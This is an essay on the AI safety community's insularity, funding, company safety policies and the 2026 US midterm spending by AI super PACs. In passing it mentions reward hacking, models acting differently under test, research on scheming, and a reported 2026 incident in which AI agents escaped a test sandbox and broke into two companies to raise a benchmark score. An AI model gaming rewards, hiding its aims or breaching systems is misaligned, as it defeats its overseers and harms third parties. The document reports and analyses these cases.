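Many people who share MIRI's fears have kept to research. Some are theorists, such as the staff of the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes a mathematical approach to alignment. Others publish mainly on forums, belong to university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or work on safety teams at the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and non-profits increasingly do this work because they have more money than universities and can move faster.

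These groups are closed in different ways. Anyone can read LessWrong, but a researcher who wants to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. This criticism of the network comes from Transformer, a publication inside it whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving.

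A group can stay technical while its members go into government. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, left to become head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the organisation continued its theoretical research.

### What Ahmed and her colleagues found

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024, *First Monday*) is the fullest study of the community by outsiders. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people interested in AI safety. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her co-authors began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was putting a lot of money into the community. They wanted to know how the money would affect a group that was already close-knit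 and well placed.

Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the AI safety community keeps itself going through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. Their framework, epistemic culture, comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how physicists and molecular biologists produce knowledge. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then analysed four places where the community develops and spreads them: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A later, separate study used interviews, and an announcement from UC Santa Cruz (2025) describes its preliminary findings.

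The article's main claim is that the four activities reinforce one another. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers that other members post. By then the same community has shaped her reading, her friendships and her career.

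Forecasts give students interested in AI safety a reason to hurry. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy shared a draft report on LessWrong that put the median date for AI able to transform the economy at about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. A reader who trusted her now expected to have ten fewer years to prepare, based on a document that no journal had reviewed.

Prizes can draw in outsiders, but on the funder's terms. In September 2022, two months before FTX went bankrupt, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the risks and timing of advanced AI. Anyone could enter, including critics, but the fund chose the question.

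Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund had also paid for computer science professors to take time off from teaching, and that some of them treated this as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideas behind it. Other people told Ahmed they didn't agree with all of effective altruism but really liked the community. If that is common, arguing with members about the probability of extinction won't do much to weaken their attachment to the community.

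The study describes a community that is both closed and influential. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so Ahmed and her colleagues expect them to keep shaping debates about AI wherever the arguments begin. Ahmed also complained that the community has no habit of disclosure, and said she had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

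This is good evidence about how the community recruits and keeps people, but weaker evidence that AI safety is unusually closed. Many academic fields have their own jargon, prizes and friendships, and Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. They also use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did, since they don't require the recognised expertise that many AI safety researchers were still trying to earn.

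### Later evidence on who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers. Both fields look insular, because they found that researchers mostly stay within their own field and that the links between the two are fragile.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. But the classifier put each paper in a single category, and the ethics category was for research on harms to people and groups, so the categories themselves produced some of that gap. It is more telling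 that 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which researchers can produce without talking to anyone outside the laboratory.

The community's habits of checking its own work may also be weak. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the exercise a pilot. Ten papers are enough to show that independent checks aren't the norm, but too few to estimate how rare they are.

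### A technical problem leaves outsiders little to do

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, helped make the subject respectable. It turned a philosophical worry about superintelligence into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees might switch off its camera.

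This was good framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, since machine learning researchers could work on the robot without believing anything about human extinction. But voters and senators can do little about a technical problem like the robot's camera. Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. They think the technical framing also affects fundraising, policymaking and the kind of people who join.

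Framing AI safety as a technical problem was partly a choice. A faulty robot also raises the question of who may sell it before the fault is fixed, which is for a legislature to decide. MIRI's research was at least as technical as anyone's, yet it turned to government. So a technical framing can explain why researchers don't think of the state first, but not why they would stay away once someone has shown them what a law could do.

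### Employers, friends and funders

A researcher on a company's safety team needs permission to publish. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. He said this affected which projects people would start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't clear. His account is anonymous and covers one company. But OpenAI's exit agreements had also threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, a clause it dropped after the agreements became public in May 2024.

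Researchers outside the AI companies also depend on them. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. People also move back and forth between the companies and outside organizations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the leading developers, and it has hired from the foundations that fund the field. Sources interviewed by the publication Transformer generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

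Ties to AI companies probably discourage researchers from criticizing particular companies more than from working with government. An employee may be willing to advise a ministry on how to test models but avoid backing a bill that her employer opposes. These ties therefore affect what researchers ask the state for as well as whether they approach it.

### Fear of starting a race

For years some members had a strategic reason to keep quiet. They thought politicians and investors would rush to build AI if they learned how powerful it might become. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that this fear was reasonable, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was meant as a warning, helped inspire OpenAI. Members who had seen a warning help launch a new competitor might well have preferred private conversations.

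The argument became much weaker after ChatGPT's release. Governments and investors now know that AI is powerful, and they are unlikely to learn anything from another alignment seminar that would make them move faster. Researchers may still have good reason to withhold a paper on a specific technique that would make models more capable, but they can do that and still talk to legislators.

### Careers inside the field

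Academic careers depend on papers, so a doctoral student who spends a year explaining AI to legislators loses a year of publishing. The growth that Silva and Oduro measured makes it easier to stay in technical networks, since a student can now specialise in safety and still publish at the main machine learning conferences.

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

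Researchers who find a three-month review too slow will probably dislike waiting two years for a bill to pass. They also get their reputations, and often their next jobs, from a few people who already know their work. They get little credit from universities or forums for persuading officials.

### Company policies as a private substitute for law

The AI community tried rules without legal force fairly early. Several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and Belfield counted more than a dozen later sets from other groups. These principles were too general to guide an engineer's daily work.

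Company safety policies are more specific. Anthropic published the first well-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its safety levels are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company tests models for particular dangers as they become more capable, and must have stronger precautions in place if a model crosses a threshold. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if the precautions weren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

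For a safety researcher inside a company, such a policy serves some of the purposes of a law. If she shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the policy may oblige her managers to act, without her having to convince legislators. The policy also gives her technical work, such as designing the test, a direct effect on decisions.

AI companies, unlike loggers who follow the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, wrote their own policies and have mostly judged their own compliance. Silva and Oduro point out that these policies were written without public deliberation and concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found that only two, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, also cover discrimination. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons, and a policy doesn't constrain a competitor that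 has none.

Legislators have since started to build on these private rules. Under the Illinois law, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill, GAAIA, under which licensed auditors would also judge whether the precautions were adequate and suggest better ones. The bill as described gave nobody the power to make companies follow that advice. Company policies gave legislators a starting point, but they may also have delayed demands for legislation by giving researchers another way to get precautions adopted.

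### Anthropic and the commercial path

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for what Kriesi calls commercialisation, in which a movement organisation becomes a business. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021. They argued that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Such models are very expensive to train, so a group that accepts this argument needs investors, and investors expect products. Early money came from people close to the movement, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

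Kriesi's account doesn't fit Anthropic perfectly. He described organisations that change over time, whereas Anthropic was a company from the beginning. He also treated commercialisation as a path away from the authorities, but Anthropic has lobbied on bills and endorsed SB 53. It did, however, give hundreds of safety researchers a well-paid alternative to both universities and policy institutes.

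Critics think this path made the problem worse. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." The founders reply that others would have built the technology anyway, with less care. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can know how the past few years would have gone without Anthropic.

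### The case for staying

The simplest defence of staying within technical networks is division of labour. Policy organisations already employ lawyers and former officials who are better at persuading governments than a mathematician would be. These organisations also depend on technical results that only researchers can provide.

Suppose a law required developers to show that a model would almost never help a user attack a power station. A developer tests it 3,000 times and sees no failure. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people made a million such requests a day, that rate would allow up to about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Until researchers have better methods, no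 one could check whether developers were complying with the law.

Researchers also disagree about which laws would help. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the community's mistakes, some said it had neglected policy, and others said that campaigning for a pause was misguided. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a forum post about the same interviews, pointed out that someone could hold both views. A researcher who isn't sure whether a pause would make things better or worse has a reason not to lobby for one.

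Another reason is credibility. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the community's strongest assets are its expert standing and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. This is a stronger reason to avoid mass campaigning than to stay within technical work, since it doesn't count against advising officials.

### The charge of monoculture

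These defences all depend on the researchers producing reliable knowledge, but critics say a closed community is likely to repeat its own mistakes. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and trace it partly to the influence of the LessWrong subculture.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model are doing, is one example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability skipped the mainstream conferences and rediscovered existing methods.

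Another example is research on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people testing it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this work to the ape language research of the 1970s. Some psychologists believed that chimpanzees had learned to use sign language, until Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that it was mostly copying its trainers. Summerfield and his colleagues warned that safety researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. They did not dismiss the danger, but they wanted better experiments.

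The interviews are some evidence against the charge. The interviewer expected most respondents to hold the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he found more opposition to it than that. Members may disagree with one another more than their shared funders and friends would suggest. But one of their most common complaints was that the community was too insular. Researchers who rarely submit their work to outsiders will have trouble presenting themselves as neutral experts.

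### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, some of the people who had stayed in technical work addressed the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

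The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, but as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused OpenAI's model training and later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adjust. The breach probably explains some of the signatures, but not why the signatories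 turned to the state. The reason given in the letter was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The four developers in the earlier example faced the same problem, and it leads the signatories to the state for the same reason.

The request still involved technical work. If governments agreed to slow down, each would need a way to check that the others had done so. Inventing one would give technical experts like the signatories plenty to do.

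One letter is still poor evidence of a lasting turn, and employees risked less than usual by signing this one because their own bosses had signed it. In September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, which several of those companies opposed. Nearly 12 times as many signed the 2026 letter. Their bosses' support probably explains some of the increase, but the companies had also grown and the later request was milder.

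In an earlier letter, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, employees of the two rival companies had treated the government as the threat. They accused officials of pressing AI companies to give up their limits on military uses by making each company fear that the others would give in. The employees signed together so that everyone would know where the others stood. Learning to work together may have made the July letter easier to organise, although the two letters made opposite requests.

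### China

In China many of the best-known experts on AI safety already had positions close to the government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, is a member. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and how to counter them.

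None of them had to choose between a technical network and the state the way MIRI did. They were senior figures in state-funded institutions and could raise extreme risks through channels they already had. Like the environmentalists whom Ho called embedded activists, they gain access from this position, but it probably limits what they can say in public. American researchers can sign a letter that embarrasses their government or employer, while a Chinese adviser who disagrees with policy is more likely to say so in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

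In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. This may not reflect the advisers' influence, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials who use it may be thinking of censorship or cyberattacks as much as loss of control. Gao and Xue were eminent before they spoke about these risks, so they are better compared with Hinton and Bengio than with the founders of MIRI. Western governments listened to Hinton and Bengio quickly too.

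### What would make the others turn?

If technical framing is what keeps researchers away from policy, they should respond when governments give them technical work, such as auditing, investigating incidents or developing ways to verify an international agreement. Many of the researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" should then be willing to work on the tools it requested, even if they would never lobby for a bill.

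If company ties matter more, who approves of the work will make more difference than what work is available. Employees will speak up when their executives do, but not when the executives disagree with them. They would become more independent if a law guaranteed outside researchers access to models, or if more of the field's money came from people with no stake in the companies. The clearest test would be a strict bill that every large developer opposed, soon after an incident as alarming as the one in July 2026.

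If people kept quiet for fear of starting an AI race, we would expect them to have turned to policy already, since the race began years ago. Anyone who still cites this fear probably has another motive as well. If career incentives keep people in technical work, the change should be slower and led by younger researchers, as universities begin to give credit for policy work and the new audit laws create jobs.

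Researchers who rely on company policies will probably turn toward the state when a policy fails in public, either because a company weakens it under pressure or because a rival without one gains an advantage. Those who doubt that anyone knows which laws would work will probably wait for results. The first Illinois audits, in 2028, could persuade some of them if the auditors find problems that the companies missed.

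The division-of-labour explanation leads to the opposite prediction from the other explanations. If researchers stay in technical work because others are handling policy, they should feel less need to turn to policy as the policy organisations grow, and should step in only when those organisations run short of money or technical staff.

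## Can a small movement keep its influence once the public and opponents join in?

When few people outside government paid attention to AI, technical researchers could leave politics to others. In 2026 AI became an election issue in the United States, and specialists who had spent years explaining their worries to officials now had to share the debate with voters, party strategists and well-funded opponents.

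### Why experts do better when few people are watching

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the result of a conflict depends largely on who joins it. His opening example is a fight between a black soldier and a white policeman in a Harlem hotel in 1943. As the news spread, crowds gathered, and the fight grew into a riot that injured hundreds and that neither man could control. Schattschneider thought political disputes worked in much the same way. Whoever is winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side can gain by drawing in bystanders. But the bystanders have their own concerns and may turn the dispute into a different one.

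Pepper Culpepper developed a related idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands dealt with corporate takeovers. He calls politics quiet when an issue has low salience, meaning that ordinary voters pay it little attention. He found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted when politics was quiet. Legislators win few votes by mastering a dull subject, so they defer to people who already understand it, and journalists rely on the same people.

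In the Netherlands, many listed companies could defeat a hostile bid by issuing special shares to a friendly foundation, which would then vote against the bidder. Investors complained, and in 1997 the government proposed letting a court lift such defences once a bidder had held a large majority of the shares for a year. Meanwhile, a committee set up by the stock exchange and an association of listed companies recommended voluntary reform. A later check found that companies had changed little, and the government's bill never became law. Few Dutch voters probably had an opinion about any of this. But when executive pay became front-page news in France and the United States, managers had to accept rules they hadn't asked for.

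Culpepper was writing about managers, but a scientist who advises a ministry on an obscure chemical benefits from the same inattention. If the chemical's manufacturer also advises the ministry, though, it will usually have more staff, more data and longer relationships with officials. Quiet politics therefore helps experts influence politicians who have no firm view, and hurts them when an industry opposes them.

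Public attention can help a small expert movement, but the benefit may not last. The thalidomide scandal helped medical researchers beat the drug industry, while the atomic scientists gained from public support only until the spy scare. A movement that wants to beat an industry may have to accept that others will help decide what the law contains.

### Opponents organise too

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg proposed in 1996 that a countermovement is likely to appear when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some people's interests, and those people can find political allies. Sociologists call the result counter-mobilisation. All three conditions held for AI by the summer of 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, AI investors stood to lose money from strict rules, and they had a potential ally in the Trump administration, which wanted fewer such rules.

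The industry's allies moved first in Congress. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report, traces the fight to a clause in a May 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In August, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Consumer groups, antitrust campaigners and AI engineers who had grown rich from the technology but feared it then organised on the other side, and each camp could reasonably say it was responding to the other.

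Opponents who lose a widely watched fight can try again where fewer people are watching. The campaign against state laws continued after it lost the Senate vote. Schouten (2026) reports in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* that Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to block states from enforcing those laws.

### What professionals and radicals do to a movement

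Growth also changes a movement from within. Staggenborg showed this in a 1988 study of 13 organisations in the American movement for legal abortion, using documents and interviews with activists. Paid professionals rarely started organisations or invented new tactics, and most of that work was done by people without movement careers. The professionals came later and introduced formal procedures, which made it easier to raise money, work in coalitions and keep going when public interest fell. They also preferred lobbying to protest. The best-known organisation, NARAL, held demonstrations in its early years and became a professional lobby after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973.

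The organisations with professional managers were often the ones that lasted, so this is not a story of decline. The study can't fully separate the effect of the staff from that of events, since a movement that has just won in the Supreme Court has new reasons to lobby regardless of who works for it.

The AI safety community had paid staff almost from the start, so the change to watch for is in the kind of professionals it employs. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, the main pro-regulation network in the 2026 elections. People with that background know how to choose candidates who can win and messages that poll well, but their choices might differ from an alignment researcher's.

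Movements also attract radicals, who will do things the founders would not. They may make the moderates look reasonable or the whole movement look dangerous, and either outcome is known as a radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested these possibilities in two online experiments, published in 2022, with a total of 2,772 participants. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

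Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the difference in support must have come from what people read. But participants read about two clearly separate groups, with no opponent trying to convince them that the groups were the same. The experiments also measured the public's opinions, and a senator's aide may react differently.

Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies protest movements, worked on a survey that questioned the same people before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else in the news could have contributed.

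The finding about agendas may matter most for AI safety. MIRI has a very radical agenda, a worldwide halt, but pursues it through books and briefings. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect MIRI to make milder groups more popular.

### Should AI safety become a popular movement?

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against building a popular movement. He wrote it about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their September 2025 book for general readers. Leicht observes that most people who want AI regulated did not come to that view through arguments about losing control of it. He argues that organisers would have to recruit them by appealing to worries about jobs, the environment or large technology companies, and he expects those worries to take over the movement.

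He also thinks a mass movement would struggle to keep up with the subject. Specialists can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but people who have marched for it may see that as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has gone down, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the number stops falling.

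Leicht's other concern is credibility. He attributes the Senate's 99–1 vote partly to opposition that looked genuine, voiced by conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety donors had visibly paid to organise conservative voters, supporters of the clause could have dismissed the calls to senators as staged, even those from people who would have objected anyway. Protesters' mistakes would also damage experts funded by the same foundations. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart, and shared funding would make that hard. He prefers narrowly focused organisations such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

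Social Change Lab and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, argue instead that inside work is fragile without public support. An official who grants access can withdraw it, and a new government need not listen to the last one's advisers. PauseAI works through lawmakers as well as crowds. In August 2025 its British branch organised a letter in which 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. This resembled the indirect pressure that Lipsky described.

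Policies can be fragile. President Biden's reporting rule for AI developers and the ABM Treaty both ended when a later president disagreed with them, but the British AI institute survived a change of government without a mass movement behind it. Public support protects a policy only if people know about it. Few voters would have punished Trump for cancelling a rule about safety tests, even if they wanted AI regulated in general.

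Leicht's prediction about competing concerns looks accurate after 2026, when data centres, household bills and jobs were far more prominent in the campaign than loss of control. His claim about changing demands looks weaker. California officials revived two of SB 1047's main ideas two years after the veto, so some demands can evidently last long enough for a movement to learn them.

The premise about credibility is harder to test. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials trust safety researchers less after a protest or an expensive campaign. Surveying the same congressional staff before and after would help. The 2026 elections are also a poor test of what happens when safety advocates build a movement, because hostility to AI spread for reasons that had little to do with the advocates. The community increasingly had to decide whether to join a popular movement that already existed.

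### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First, which started a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

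Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the money from going toward elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

These networks received only part of the AI industry's political money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that wants tighter campaign finance rules, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and non-profits. Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the post-election report it filed on 3 December, lists about $171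 million in spending between 15 October and 23 November, more than either AI network spent in the whole campaign. An AI executive could therefore gain influence in Washington without an AI super PAC.

Estimates of how much the AI networks spent vary. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own numbers, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. ynet reports lower figures of $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side.

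The counts probably differ because they include different groups and because some cover only direct spending on federal candidates. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, as Libnanews found in its federal filing, but $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding these transfers to what those committees then spent would count the same dollars twice. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, says that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. The press counts also predate the reports due on 3 December, so the final totals may differ.

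The pro-regulation side seems to have spent at least as much as its opponents by all of these counts except the Campaign Legal Center's, which measures donations and covers more of the industry.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The largest fight took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

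Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to punish its critics in 2024. The idea is to make an example of one politician so that others keep quiet. A group doesn't have to spend $8 million in every district if legislators believe it might do so in theirs.

The defeat was a weaker warning than it first appeared. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. Between them, the two networks spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so he can't have lost simply because the industry outspent his supporters. The attacks may have worked anyway, or his supporters' spending may have reminded voters that AI interests were funding him too. He may also just have faced a strong local candidate.

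The attack later hurt its sponsors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. A losing candidate has reason to say so, but the donors' withdrawal suggests he was at least partly right.

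Both networks had spent heavily in the primaries. By late October, Sledge found, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A donation to a legislator who is certain to win can still help a lobbyist get a meeting, so in Culpepper's terms, the group had tried noisy politics and was returning to quieter politics.

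### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. The table gives some of the results. Many of the figures come from White's (2026) race-by-race account, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and others from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Guardrails Alliance, which appears twice in the table, is a pro-regulation super PAC that started in June.

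| Candidate | Party | Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for her, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, House | $590,000 for him from Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina, House | $509,000 for her in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
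| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, House | $960,000 for him in the primary from Public First | Lost |
| Gabe Evans | Republican | Colorado, House | $600,000 against him from Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for him in the primary from Public First | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
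| Jared Moskowitz | Democrat | Florida, House | Over $300,000 for him in the primaries from Leading the Future | Won |

A network can achieve a high win rate by backing likely winners, so its overall record may be a misleading measure of its influence. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, or 85 per cent, had won when NDTV Profit published its report, with two races still uncalled. Public First's record was 10 of 17, or 59 per cent. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who are in even contests, it can expect 42 winners, or 88 per cent, even if its money never changes a vote.

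Fairshake's win rate depended heavily on which races it chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Comparing the AI networks would require the same breakdown for each.

Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds. After he became governor-elect of Florida, he supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

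### Why the elections don't settle the argument

The evidence doesn't support as simple a reading of the midterm results as that of Public First's Carson, who called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The main Republican Senate super PAC spent more than $558 million and lost its five biggest races, and AI isn't a plausible main explanation for any of those losses.

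The results by party fit this explanation. If voters had been rewarding support for AI regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Both groups mostly lost in close races, while Democrats backed by either network did well. There were too few races for this to be conclusive, but party seems to have mattered more than which AI network backed a candidate.

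Even Graham's defeat is ambiguous. South Carolina had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the largest AI donations came in the last weeks, when the seat already looked vulnerable. The money may have gone to her because she was losing. A better test would compare her vote with that of other Republicans on the same ballot who had said little about AI.

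Anger at data centres probably helped some Democrats. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits this anger with helping the party. In *The AI Election* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads about holding technology companies to account. The Project is an advocacy group that wants candidates to use this message, but campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it.

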